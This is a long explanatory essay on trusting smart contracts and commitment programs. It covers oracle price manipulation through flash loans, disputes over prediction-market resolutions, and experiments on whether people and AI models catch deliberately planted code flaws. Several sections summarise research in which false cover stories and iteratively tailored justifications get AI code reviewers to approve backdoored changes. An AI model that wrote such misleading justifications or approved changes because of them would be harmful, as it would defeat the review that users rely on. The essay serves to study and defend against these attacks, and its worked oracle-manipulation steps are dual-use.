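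Someone can tamper with an instrument without anyone else's cooperation. A Polymarket trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 18°C on 15 April, and made a profit of $21,398 when the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden rise. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other station in the area recorded the rise. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the police. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at a different airport.

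### A price that one trade can move

Many smart contracts depend on prices. For example, a lending program might promise lenders that every loan is backed by collateral worth at least twice as much. The collateral is a token, and the program values it by reading the token's price from a trading pool on the same blockchain.

A common type of pool holds two assets and accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so its price is $1,000 per token. If a buyer pays in $1,000,000, the pool has $2,000,000 and must keep 500 tokens for the product to stay at one billion, so the buyer receives the other 500.

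| | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| After the purchase | 500 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 |
| After the buyer sells the tokens back | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) gives the general formulas. If the pool starts with D dollars, raising the price by a factor r takes D(√r − 1) dollars. If other traders then bring the price back to normal, the buyer loses D(√r + 1/√r − 2) dollars. With D = $1,000,000 and r = 4, the buyer pays in $1,000,000 and loses $500,000, because they bought 500 tokens at twice the usual price.

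The buyer suffers this loss only if others can trade before the buyer sells. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and nobody else can act between them. The buyer can therefore push the price up, use the inflated price and sell the tokens back in one transaction, losing only the fees.

The buyer doesn't need a million dollars either. A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender can safely lend large sums without collateral. An attacker who owns 100 tokens can proceed as follows:

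1. Take a flash loan of $1,000,000 and buy 500 tokens, which raises the price to $4,000.
2. Deposit the original 100 tokens with the lending program, which values them at $400,000 and lends $200,000 against them.
3. Sell the 500 tokens back to the pool for $1,000,000.
4. Repay the flash loan, keep the $200,000 and abandon the collateral, which is worth $100,000.

The attacker gains $100,000, less fees, at the lenders' expense. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) points out that a failed attempt costs only the transaction fee. Every line of the lending program does what it appears to do, and even a formal proof of the code would normally assume truthful inputs.

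### What averaging buys

The lending program can use an average of past prices instead of the current one. *Ormer* (2024) describes how the contract adds the price to a running total once per block (a batch of transactions). It calculates the average over the last 150 blocks, or half an hour on Ethereum, by subtracting the total from 150 blocks ago from the current total and dividing by 150. If 149 readings are 1,000 and one is 4,000, the average is only 1,020.

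If the contract reads the price at the end of each block, a flash loan no longer works, because the attacker has to repay it before the reading. The attacker must instead use money that doesn't have to be repaid so soon, and leave the price distorted while other traders can respond.

Each reading of 4,000 adds 20 to the average, so an attacker who holds the price there for all 150 blocks brings the average to 4,000. If other traders push the price back down after every block, this costs $500,000 each time, or $75 million in total. A single spike to 451,000 produces the same average but, by the formula above, costs the attacker only about $19.3 million. The spike is cheaper because, as Müller and colleagues emphasise, once the price has tripled, each further increase costs less than the one before. A median, the middle value of the 150 readings, would be unaffected by the spike, so the attacker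 would have to distort about half of the readings.

These sums hold only if plenty of people are ready to sell. The attacker would have to buy 75,000 tokens from them to keep the price up for 150 blocks. If other people own only 5,000, they will have none left to sell after ten blocks, and the attacker can then keep the price up at no further cost. Averaging therefore does little to protect tokens that few people trade.

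An attacker can also get around the average by controlling two blocks in a row. The attacker makes the purchase at the end of one block and reverses it at the start of the next, before anyone else can trade. The attacker needs about $20 million for a few seconds but gets nearly all of it back. The danger seems mostly theoretical so far. *Galaxy Era* (2025) cites a search of Ethereum data from September 2022 onwards that found no pattern of people exploiting consecutive blocks.

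The drawback of this protection is that an average always lags behind the current price. If the token crashes from $1,000 to $400, the average thirty blocks later is still $880. The program then lends $440 against a token worth $400, so borrowers can profit without manipulating anything. A shorter window reduces the lag but makes manipulation easier. *ACon²* (2022) attributes a theft from the lending service Inverse Finance to a short window.

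### From bZx to YieldBlox

The lending service bZx lost money to a flash loan attack of this kind in February 2020. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs the attack from the blockchain's records. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from bZx and used some of it to buy sUSD, a token that tracks the dollar, on two exchanges. One ETH normally bought 268.30 sUSD, but after these purchases it bought only about 108. The attacker then got more sUSD at the normal rate from a third market, deposited sUSD with bZx as collateral, and borrowed more ETH than the collateral was worth.

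The attacker made 2,381 ETH, or roughly $640,000 at the normal rate, and could have made $1.1 million with better-chosen amounts. bZx took its prices from both of the exchanges on which the attacker had bought sUSD. Two sources gave no more protection than one, because the same loan was large enough to move both. (bZx lost about $350,000 to another flash loan attack that month, but *FlashSyn* (2022) traces that one to a logic error in its code.)

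An attacker exploited the same weakness six years later, on 22 February 2026, at YieldBlox, which ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain. According to *The YieldBlox $10M Oracle Heist*, by the pseudonymous developer ohmygod (2026), the attacker pushed the price of a thinly traded token from about $1 to $107 and borrowed more than $10 million against it. Albert (2026), in *Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026*, puts the losses from attacks on outside services that contracts rely on at over $630 million by July. That figure comes from a company in the industry and includes attacks that did not involve price reports.

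### Is it fraud if the code allows it?

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform for trading and lending. He traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, then borrowed against contracts whose value depended on that price. He called this a legal trading strategy and later returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

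A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdicts in 2025. He threw out the commodities charges because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge noted that Mango had no terms of service and saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, since the platform measured its value automatically.

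Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repaying, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also argue that the program is no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, and that people could pause or change it, as they did after the theft. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

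The acquittal doesn't establish that everything the code permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and that Mango's lack of rules didn't excuse them. Still, other defendants have begun to use the case. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a lawyer citing it in defense of two brothers accused of tricking trading bots.

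A reader of a commitment program should therefore ask for written terms alongside the code. If the terms of the deposit forbid either party to pay or obstruct the monitor, a firm that does so has broken an explicit promise, and the neighbour can show those terms to a court even though the ten lines of code worked as written.

### When voters decide what happened

A prediction market's contract has to pay whoever turns out to be right, so someone must decide disputed questions. Polymarket uses a service called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, and others have two hours to challenge it with a bond of their own. After a second challenge, UMA's token holders vote on the answer, and those with more tokens have more votes. The vote takes about two days.

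In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed mineral deal. The market resolved to "yes" even though no agreement existed. Traders challenged the result, and a large holder of UMA tokens cast enough votes to sway the outcome (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

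The bonds offer little protection when so much money is at stake. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a $16 million market on whether the US government would declassify its UFO files in 2025, which resolved to "yes" although the government had released no documents. Bonds on such questions are typically about $750, so the real safeguard is the vote, which a few people can dominate. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports from the same investigation that some voters had also bet on the questions they were deciding.

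An unpopular verdict isn't always corrupt, though. In 2025, UMA's voters caused an outcry by deciding that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had not worn a suit. Users accused large token holders of manipulation, but The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had ruled the same way on a similar outfit in May. The market's rules left room for argument about what counts as a suit, so an honest voter could have decided either way.

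### Careless authors and dishonest ones

In the thefts from bZx, Mango and YieldBlox, outsiders seem to have exploited price sources that the programs' authors had chosen badly. An author who wanted a way out could publish the same code on purpose. The author would pick a thinly traded token, wait until others had deposited enough money, carry out the attack from an anonymous account and then claim to be a victim too. As with the hash-guarded branch, readers could not tell from the code whether the author had made a mistake or planned the theft.

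A bad choice of input is weak evidence of dishonesty, since careless authors often make such choices too. Ten months after the bZx attack, the lending platform Warp Finance was still using the current price from a single pool, without averaging. It lost about $7.8 million, according to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026). Other mistakes bring no gain to anyone who might have planned them. In February 2026 the lending platform Moonwell lost $1.78 million because faulty price code, written with help from an AI model, undervalued one of its tokens, as the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) records.

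Evidence about the author's conduct is more useful. An author who withdrew their own money shortly before the attack, or bought the token that the attacker used as collateral, would look suspicious. Records of how the author chose the input can also help, especially if they show that the author kept it after a reviewer warned about it. If the author has published several programs and the mistakes in them never hurt the author, they may have been planned, because honest mistakes sometimes should. Tracing the stolen money may lead only to an account with no known owner.

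Most of this evidence appears after the promise has failed. Before relying on the program, the reader can run a simpler test by asking the author to switch to an input that is harder to manipulate. A refusal should worry the reader, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because a better source may not exist. *ACon²* observes, for example, that the operators of Chainlink, a large network of price reporters, have little interest in covering minor tokens. If the author can't offer a better input, the reader shouldn't rely on the program even if the author is honest, because an outsider could exploit the same weakness.

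### Making a false report cost more than it earns

Müller and colleagues propose treating a price source as safe if distorting it would cost much more than anyone could gain by doing so. The same test works for monitors and voters.

Using several sources makes an attack harder if the attacker has to corrupt each one separately. The deposit program could have three monitors and act when two of them report a breach. The firm would then have to silence two people to escape, and the neighbour would have to bribe two to invent a breach. One heated sensor would have had little effect on the median temperature from several weather stations around Paris.

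When the input is a price, the amount of money in the sources matters more than the number of sources. Müller and colleagues show that if traders instantly even out price differences between pools, the pools behave like one large pool, and it makes no difference whether the program takes the mean or the median. If the pools are separate, the median is safer against large distortions, as long as each pool's weight is proportional to the money in it. With equal weights, an attacker can distort just the smallest pools.

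None of this helps if someone manipulates the market itself. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* distinguishes between an oracle that reports a false price and one that accurately reports the price in a manipulated market. Chainlink has an interest in drawing this distinction because it sells price reports, but the distinction is still useful. Adding more honest reporters would not have protected Mango, because MNGO really was trading at the inflated price.

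A bond makes lying expensive for the monitor. Suppose the monitor posts a bond of S units. If it conceals a breach, there is a probability q that someone proves it and the monitor loses the bond. The firm will pay at most 100 units for silence, so the bond deters the bribe if q × S is more than 100. If the chance of exposure is one half, the bond has to be more than 200 units, twice the deposit it protects. Someone also has to decide whether the monitor lied, and the firm could try to bribe that person instead.

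Delays give people time to find and challenge a false report, and they do little harm to the parties to the deposit. The program could hold the money until day 37 and, until then, accept reports of any breach that happened before day 30. This would also fix the mistake about late reports. A lending program has less time for delays because it may need to sell a borrower's collateral quickly when prices fall.

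A limit on losses works even when every other defence has failed. In the lending example with averaged prices, borrowers profit from abandoning their collateral only if the average rises above $2,000. The cheapest way to raise it that far, a single price spike, costs the attacker about $10.4 million. If the program never lends more than $5 million in total against the token, the attack can't make a profit unless the attacker controls consecutive blocks or has bought up most of the supply. The limit has to be a fixed sum of money, because an attacker who raises the price also raises any limit set as a percentage of the collateral's value.

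## How often does code review find what was hidden on purpose?

A reader can ask the author for a better price source, a tighter pause rule or the origin of a strange constant, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Wheeler's test of countermeasures, described earlier, measured what tools would catch. Other experiments test reviewers, either people or AI models, by having them search working code for planted flaws without telling them what the flaws are.

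These experiments differ in two ways that affect how to read their results. Some use flaws designed to escape notice, but some of the largest tests of AI reviewers use only honest mistakes. The experiments also differ in whether they count it as a success when a reviewer points to the right line without understanding what it does.

### Students who rigged a voting machine

Researchers at Rice University built a simple voting machine called Hack-a-Vote, about 2,000 lines of Java, and used it in a graduate course on computer security. They published the results in 2004. Pairs of students spent two weeks playing dishonest developers, hiding flaws that would let someone rig or disrupt an election without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to audit the systems of two other pairs. The auditors had to rely on the altered code and their memory of the original, because an automatic comparison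 would have shown every change immediately.

Some pairs of students designed hidden triggers to evade testing. One program added votes for a chosen party only on terminals numbered above two, because the students expected a tester to set up only one or two machines. Another started cheating only after a certain number of votes. It identified the favoured candidate by a hash of the name, so the name did not appear in the code.

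Other pairs attacked the login, where a voter types a PIN supplied by an election official. One version accepted any PIN longer than nine digits, and another accepted 1776, a number the program already used for an innocent purpose. A third started its random number generator from the number of seconds past the hour, which left only 3,600 possible starting points. A voter who knew two recent PINs could work out new ones and vote again.

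The most subtle flaw changed how the program compares candidates. Hack-a-Vote counts votes in a table with one entry per candidate, and two functions determine whether a vote belongs to an existing entry. One team rewrote them so that the program treated two candidates as the same person if one name was the beginning of the other. If Ann Lee and Ann Leeson ran against each other, one of them would get the votes of both, and the other would disappear from the results. A test would give the right totals unless it included two such names.

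About two thirds of the flaws were found by both auditing pairs. Every flaw was found by at least one pair, except an added start-up option that disrupted a terminal's connection to the officials' console. If every pair had the same chance of finding any flaw, and the pairs succeeded or failed independently, the two-thirds figure would mean that one pair finds about 82% of flaws (since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67) and that two pairs together miss about 3%.

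The count is probably too optimistic, because it includes flaws that the auditors noticed but misunderstood. For example, they saw that someone had altered the comparison of candidates but didn't work out what the change would do to an election. The altered code contained a bug of its own, which may have confused them.

The auditors also had advantages that readers of a stranger's program lack. They had just spent two weeks working with the same software, so they could often tell what was new. The original code was clean and well commented, and the rules forbade rewriting major parts of it. They all knew that their classmates had planted something. But they were students with only a week for the audit, and they had other courses at the same time.

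Commercial voting software is far longer than Hack-a-Vote. Diebold's had more than 50,000 lines, 25 times the size, so the Hack-a-Vote figures can't be assumed to hold for it. An employee of a company that reviewed Diebold's software put the chance of hidden malicious code going undetected at 99.9%, though this was an opinion, not a measurement.

### Experts and a hundred lines

A 2007 experiment used expert reviewers and much less code. Ka-Ping Yee planted three bugs in a 100-line stretch of Pvote, a voting program Yee had designed to be easy to check. One bug was easy to find, one was of medium difficulty and one was hard. The reviewers spent about 20 person-hours searching, or 12 minutes per line. They found the easy and medium bugs but not the hard one.

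The computer scientist David Wagner, who ran the study with Yee, later posted an altered copy of Pvote online for anyone to try. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces his account. The reviewers knew which 100 lines to search and that these contained at least one bug. They also had a detailed written argument that the unaltered program was secure. Yee and Wagner chose a bug that the usual pre-election test would miss. In that test, officials cast a few ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals.

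The reviewers could question the program's authors, but the authors told them to expect lies. To save time, though, the two sides agreed that the authors would truthfully answer any factual question the reviewers could in principle settle with a tool or an independent source, such as how a feature of Python works or what the program does when it runs. The reader of a commitment program could divide questions the same way. If the author of the deposit program says that only two lines move money, the neighbour can confirm this with a text search, but if the author says that an odd-looking branch is there for safety, the neighbour has to work through the argument alone.

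Three bugs are far too few to estimate a miss rate. The result is still discouraging, because the reviewers were experts, the program was short and clear, and they had been warned and told where to look. Yee and Wagner also added their bugs to a program they had designed to be secure, which gave them less freedom than an author who designs the whole program around a trick, as the winners of the underhanded contests did.

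### AI reviewers and honest mistakes

AI models can now review far more code than people can. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and the cryptography library OpenSSL. Each change had accidentally introduced a security flaw that developers learned of only after accepting the change. The models received the change, its short description and the rest of the program, with no hint about the flaw. They got credit only if they explained the flaw's cause.

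The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol did best, but their lead over the next two, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, was small enough to be due to chance.

Combining several models helps less than their individual miss rates suggest, because some flaws are hard for every model. Each of the best four missed about a quarter of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed about one flaw in 256, or roughly one of the 265. All eight models together still missed 23. The same caution applies to the 3% estimate for Hack-a-Vote, and no one in the Pvote experiment found the hard bug.

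In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, often in the same function, but gave the wrong explanation. One flaw, for example, arose because part of a program had switched to a new way of numbering its tables while another part still used the old one. A general warning about array bounds at that spot received no credit because it would not have helped a developer fix the mistake.

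A reviewer who flags the right line but explains the flaw wrongly can still help a reader decide whether to rely on a program, because the flag draws attention to that line. But this only works if the reviewer doesn't raise similar alarms everywhere. Tools that try to limit alarms miss more flaws. OpenAI's security plugin found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security tool found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

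### What a good excuse does

Whoever writes a decoy usually gets to explain the code too. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false explanation helps. They reversed real security fixes, which brought back the original flaws, and presented each reversal under 15 different cover stories. These included claims that the change was a tidy-up, that it had earlier approval, and that customers were suffering an outage. Eight AI reviewers, whose instructions didn't mention security, then had to approve or reject 1,062 of these changes.

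Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every story. The other five (GPT-5.4-nano, Grok Code Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) averaged about 20 points lower, and they fell below 40% under the most effective stories. Individual models were vulnerable to different stories. The plea about suffering customers cut Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10%, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned for longer in response to it and rejected 80%.

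The stories that worked best made claims a reviewer couldn't check, such as that a colleague had already approved the change or that other software required it. Stories that the code contradicted did worse. If the description listed new tests and the change contained none, even a weak reviewer often noticed. GLM-5 was most vulnerable to claims of earlier approval. When the same code came with a different story, it rejected more than 80% of the changes that had fooled it this way.

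Reviewers can reject a change without understanding what is wrong with it, so Melo and colleagues also recorded how often a reviewer's stated reason was the security flaw. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands to a database, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the right reason in more than 80% of cases. For use-after-free errors, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, they did so in only 30% and 20% of cases, respectively. Reviewers often described the programming error correctly but did not connect it to an attack. This matters little for a commitment program, because its reader can refuse it for the error alone.

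These rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. Melo and colleagues started with 2,250 changes and removed the more than half that both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had rejected. The rates therefore describe the harder cases, and those two models score lower than they would on the full set. The benchmark also contains no harmless changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

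*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with known security flaws and, for comparison, 250 repaired files. In one condition the prompt did not indicate whether the file was safe, and in another it stated that the file did not contain the type of flaw in question. The table shows how often each model reported a flaw.

| Model | Flawed files, no hint | Repaired files, no hint | Flawed files, told they were safe | Repaired files, told they were safe |
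|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

The false reassurance reduced detection by 6.9 to 93.5 percentage points, and the drop was smallest for the strongest model. But the high detection rates without a hint are weak evidence that the models can recognize flaws, because most models reported a flaw in almost every file, repaired or not. GPT-4o-mini's warnings gave practically no indication of whether a file was flawed.

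The reassurance mainly changed how readily each model raised an alarm. It did not make the models worse at telling flawed files from repaired ones, and for Sonnet 4.5 the gap between the two grew from about 2 points to about 21. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a study by Shahriar and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about eight models, using hints such as a note that an automatic analysis had marked the code safe.

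Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of the alarms about repaired files by hand and found that a quarter pointed to a genuine bug other than the repaired one. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. They also checked the reasons the models gave when they correctly called a file flawed. Without a hint, 46% of Opus 4.5's correct verdicts rested on a problem unrelated to the known flaw, as did 71% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A test that records only "flawed" or "safe" would count these verdicts as successes.

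### An author who can rehearse

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tried to get flawed code past the review systems that real projects use. They reintroduced 33 known flaws into private copies of 20 projects whose developers use Claude Code or CodeRabbit, two popular AI reviewers. When the code changes were described neutrally, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. A bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four approvals.

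Stock phrases, such as claims that an expert had written the code or that it was certainly correct, gained the attackers almost nothing and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. In one case, Claude Code wrote that security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a comment. The weakness of stock phrases may explain why researchers disagree about how easily text can mislead AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* describes a 100-sample study by Thornton in which deceptive comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

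Tailored arguments worked much better. The attackers had an AI model write a justification for each change, tested it on their own copy of the reviewer, and revised it in response to the objections. The reviewers approved 32 of the 33 changes. One description contained a mathematical proof that the removed check could never have mattered. The proof assumed what the check was there to guarantee, but Claude Code still gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. When the researchers resubmitted the successful versions, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%, so the original approvals were partly due to chance.

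This result also applies to commitment programs. An author who knows which model the neighbour will use can privately test programs against it, as with the free tools in Wheeler's test. A model that has passed a thousand honest programs and caught a hundred clumsy decoys may still pass the author's deceptive program, because the author chose it to get past that model. Readers can make such testing harder by not announcing which models they will use, much as Wheeler suggested keeping some defences secret.

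Removing the persuasive text can also help. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted only the description, 13 of the 32 changes still got through. Also deleting the commit message (a short note stored with the change) and the code comments restored detection in every case where the text had prevented it. *Trusting the Tool* reports a similar finding from the ALIBI project, which hid flaws behind false safety claims in comments. There, separating the code from its comments protected the reviewer better than an instruction to distrust the comments.

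The reader of a commitment program loses little by deleting its comments before review. In Iglesias's contest entry, deleting the false comment would have left a 64-digit number with no explanation, which is a good reason to refuse the program. Names can mislead too, as `emergencyStop` did in the Tornado Cash proposal. A tool can replace every name with a neutral one before the reviewer sees the code, although that also makes an honest program harder to follow.

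The one change that never passed review used `eval`, which runs text as code. CodeRabbit objected to it in every round, however the description justified it. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning, but the simplicity helped here, because the change's author can't argue around a rule that forbids a construct outright.

### Attacks in instalments

The attackers in those experiments put the whole flaw into one change. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) studied attacks that arrive in pieces, as the xz back door did. They built 208 working attacks on ten real programs and split each into two to eight changes that do no harm until the last one arrives. One attack on Pretix, a ticket-selling program, weakens three separate checks on gift cards and fails if any of the three changes is missing.

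Splitting an attack into pieces changed detection by at most five percentage points across six review systems. Mixing each piece with genuine improvements, under a description that covered both, lowered detection by 10 to 18 points. The reviewers did worst when they received a long run of mostly harmless changes at once, detecting 16 to 22% of the attacks, compared with 50 to 60% when they examined each change separately.

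A deposit that never changes avoids this problem, because the neighbour only has to read its ten lines once. The problem matters for programs that their authors or users can upgrade. A reader who has approved each of twenty upgrades has not necessarily approved their combined effect, and giving an AI reviewer all twenty at once seems to make things worse. It would be better to review each upgrade by itself and then read the resulting program from the beginning, if it is short enough.

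For larger programs, tools can reduce the amount of reading. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents LILY, which looks for back doors in new versions of a program and shows the suspicious lines to a human reviewer, who still has to recognise what they do. In one test, two releases of the language PHP differed by more than 2 million lines, and LILY's report contained 11 lines on average. Across 13 test programs, the average report was never longer than 12 lines, and every report included code that revealed the back door.

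### Searching without the source

Reviewers have much less to work with if the author supplies only an executable, because compilation removes comments and most names and rearranges the instructions. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted back doors in several open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave AI models the executables along with tools for translating machine code into a more readable form. In most tasks the model had to say where the back door was. The researchers did not try hard to hide the back doors and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily.

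The best model in that February test, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The models reported non-existent problems in clean programs 28% of the time. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the running list of results, shows how much the false-alarm rate varies between models. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the back doors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

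In one of the failures, the researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses on a network. The added code made dnsmasq run the contents of a certain field in network messages as a command. Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that runs the command, but concluded that this was probably a normal feature because dnsmasq legitimately runs scripts for other purposes. It did not check where the command came from.

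None of the models on that list dates from the second half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a harder test from August, a set of realistic tasks in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of them and Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved 26.9%. The tasks cover more than back doors, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But the same models are strong at finding flaws in source code, and that skill did not carry over well to executables. A reader who has the choice should therefore insist on the source, rebuild the program from it, and check that the result exactly matches the published executable.

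### A reader who can refuse

Most of these experiments give reviewers a harder job than the neighbour has. Reviewers must find the flaw and often explain it, while the neighbour only has to decide whether to rely on the program, and can refuse because a line is unclear. If reviewers had rejected programs for unclear lines, several of the failures described above would have been successes. The Hack-a-Vote auditors who noticed a strange comparison of candidates, but couldn't see its effect, would have rejected the program. A dnsmasq reviewer who treated any command of unknown origin as a reason to reject the program would have done the same.

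The rule burdens honest authors. Opus 4.5 reported a flaw in 88% of the repaired files, so a reader who rejected every flagged program would turn away nearly everyone. But half of the files in that study had more than about 700 lines, and an honest author with a ten-line program can usually answer an objection by rewriting the line. The reader should still limit the number of review rounds, or change reviewers between them, because a dishonest author can learn from each objection which disguises fail.

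Rejecting unclear code doesn't catch tricks in code that looks clear. The experts who missed Pvote's hard bug and the judges who missed the trick in Richards's fee delay were all looking for something wrong. Reviewers who search this way and find nothing stop when they run out of ideas or time, whether or not the program is honest.

The neighbour can instead ask reviewers to list every line that can move the money and state the exact conditions under which it runs. The deposit has two such lines, one paying the neighbour and one paying the firm. To write down when the second one runs, a reviewer must account for the date, the sender and the variable `settled`, which makes them more likely to notice that a late report of a breach triggers the refund. The reviewer can still misread a line, but the neighbour can test the written conditions against the running program.

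## Does requiring simple code help?

A reader who can refuse a program over one unclear line can also tell the author in advance that they will reject any program that isn't simple. The author then has to make the program easy to check, and the reader doesn't have to prove that a complicated one is dishonest.

There is a good case for requiring simple code. Many underhanded tricks need two distant pieces of code that affect each other, like the two definitions of `float_t` in Åkesson's warhead check. A program of n lines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of lines, which is 45 for the ten-line deposit program, about 106,000 for 460 lines, and 1.25 billion for 50,000 lines. Most pairs don't affect each other, but a reader has to check them to be sure, and a patient reader can check all 45 in the deposit program.

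The rule also burdens dishonest authors more than honest ones. If the promise itself is simple, an honest author can simplify the program with a little work, but a dishonest author who does so loses the complexity that hid the trick. If the rule defines "simple" in advance, a machine can apply it by counting lines or searching for forbidden constructs, regardless of what the author argues.

But "simple" can mean several things, and each of them lets some decoys through.

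| Requirement | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Few lines | Pvote, a voting program | a short loop whose result nobody can predict |
| A language with few misleading constructs | Vyper | a branch that opens with a secret phrase |
| A language whose programs always halt | Bitcoin Script, Simplicity | the same branch, or code that few people can read |
| A standard template | common Bitcoin payment scripts | a familiar text with the wrong account filled in |

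### The deposit as a table

The deposit program is simple enough to write as a table. The rows are the three states the program can be in, and the columns cover every message that can arrive.

| | Monitor reports a breach, before day 30 | Any other message, before day 30 | Monitor reports a breach, day 30 or later | Any other message, day 30 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holding** | pay the reader; go to Paid | no change | refund the author; go to Refunded | refund the author; go to Refunded |
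| **Paid** | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| **Refunded** | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Every message either is or isn't a breach report from the monitor, and it arrives either before day 30 or not, so it belongs in exactly one column. The 12 cells therefore cover every possible history, however many messages it contains, which no set of tests could do.

The reader can now check the whole program. Only three cells move money, all in the top row, and none refunds the author before day 30, which confirms the earlier argument about the ten lines. The program's known mistake, the refund after a late report, appears in its own cell. The repair suggested earlier would accept reports until day 37 if the breach happened before day 30. It changes the column headings but adds no cells.

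A secret trigger would show up in such a table as extra rows or columns. A clause that discards messages on day 17 needs extra columns, and one that ignores every message after the fiftieth needs dozens of extra rows to keep count.

Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of columns. Ten conditions give 1,024 columns, which is too many for most people to check but easy for a computer.

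But a table needs an interpreter, a program that reads the table and carries it out, and someone has to check the interpreter too.

### Pvote's ballot file

Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote in much this way. The program has 460 lines, less than a hundredth the length of Diebold's voting software. Yee wrote it in a restricted subset of Python that makes it deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. A separate ballot file, prepared before the election, contains finished pictures of the screens and instructions for what happens when the voter touches them, so Pvote doesn't have to lay out text or draw buttons. People can check the program once, and then check only the ballot file for each election.

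Some of the complexity that Yee removed from the program reappeared in the ballot file. Pvote was supposed to ensure that only the voter could cast the ballot, but reviewers found that a ballot file alone could break this rule. A cheat could therefore leave the program's 460 lines unchanged and tamper with the file, which looks like data. The deposit table has the same weakness, so a reader who has approved the interpreter still has to check the table's 12 cells.

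Even the program was not short enough to make reading reliable, since one planted bug survived 20 hours of expert review. Yee also concluded that fewer lines can be harder to read. For example, one line can make every decision in the deposit program:

```
recipient = NOBODY if settled else AUTHOR if day >= 30 else READER if breach else NOBODY
```

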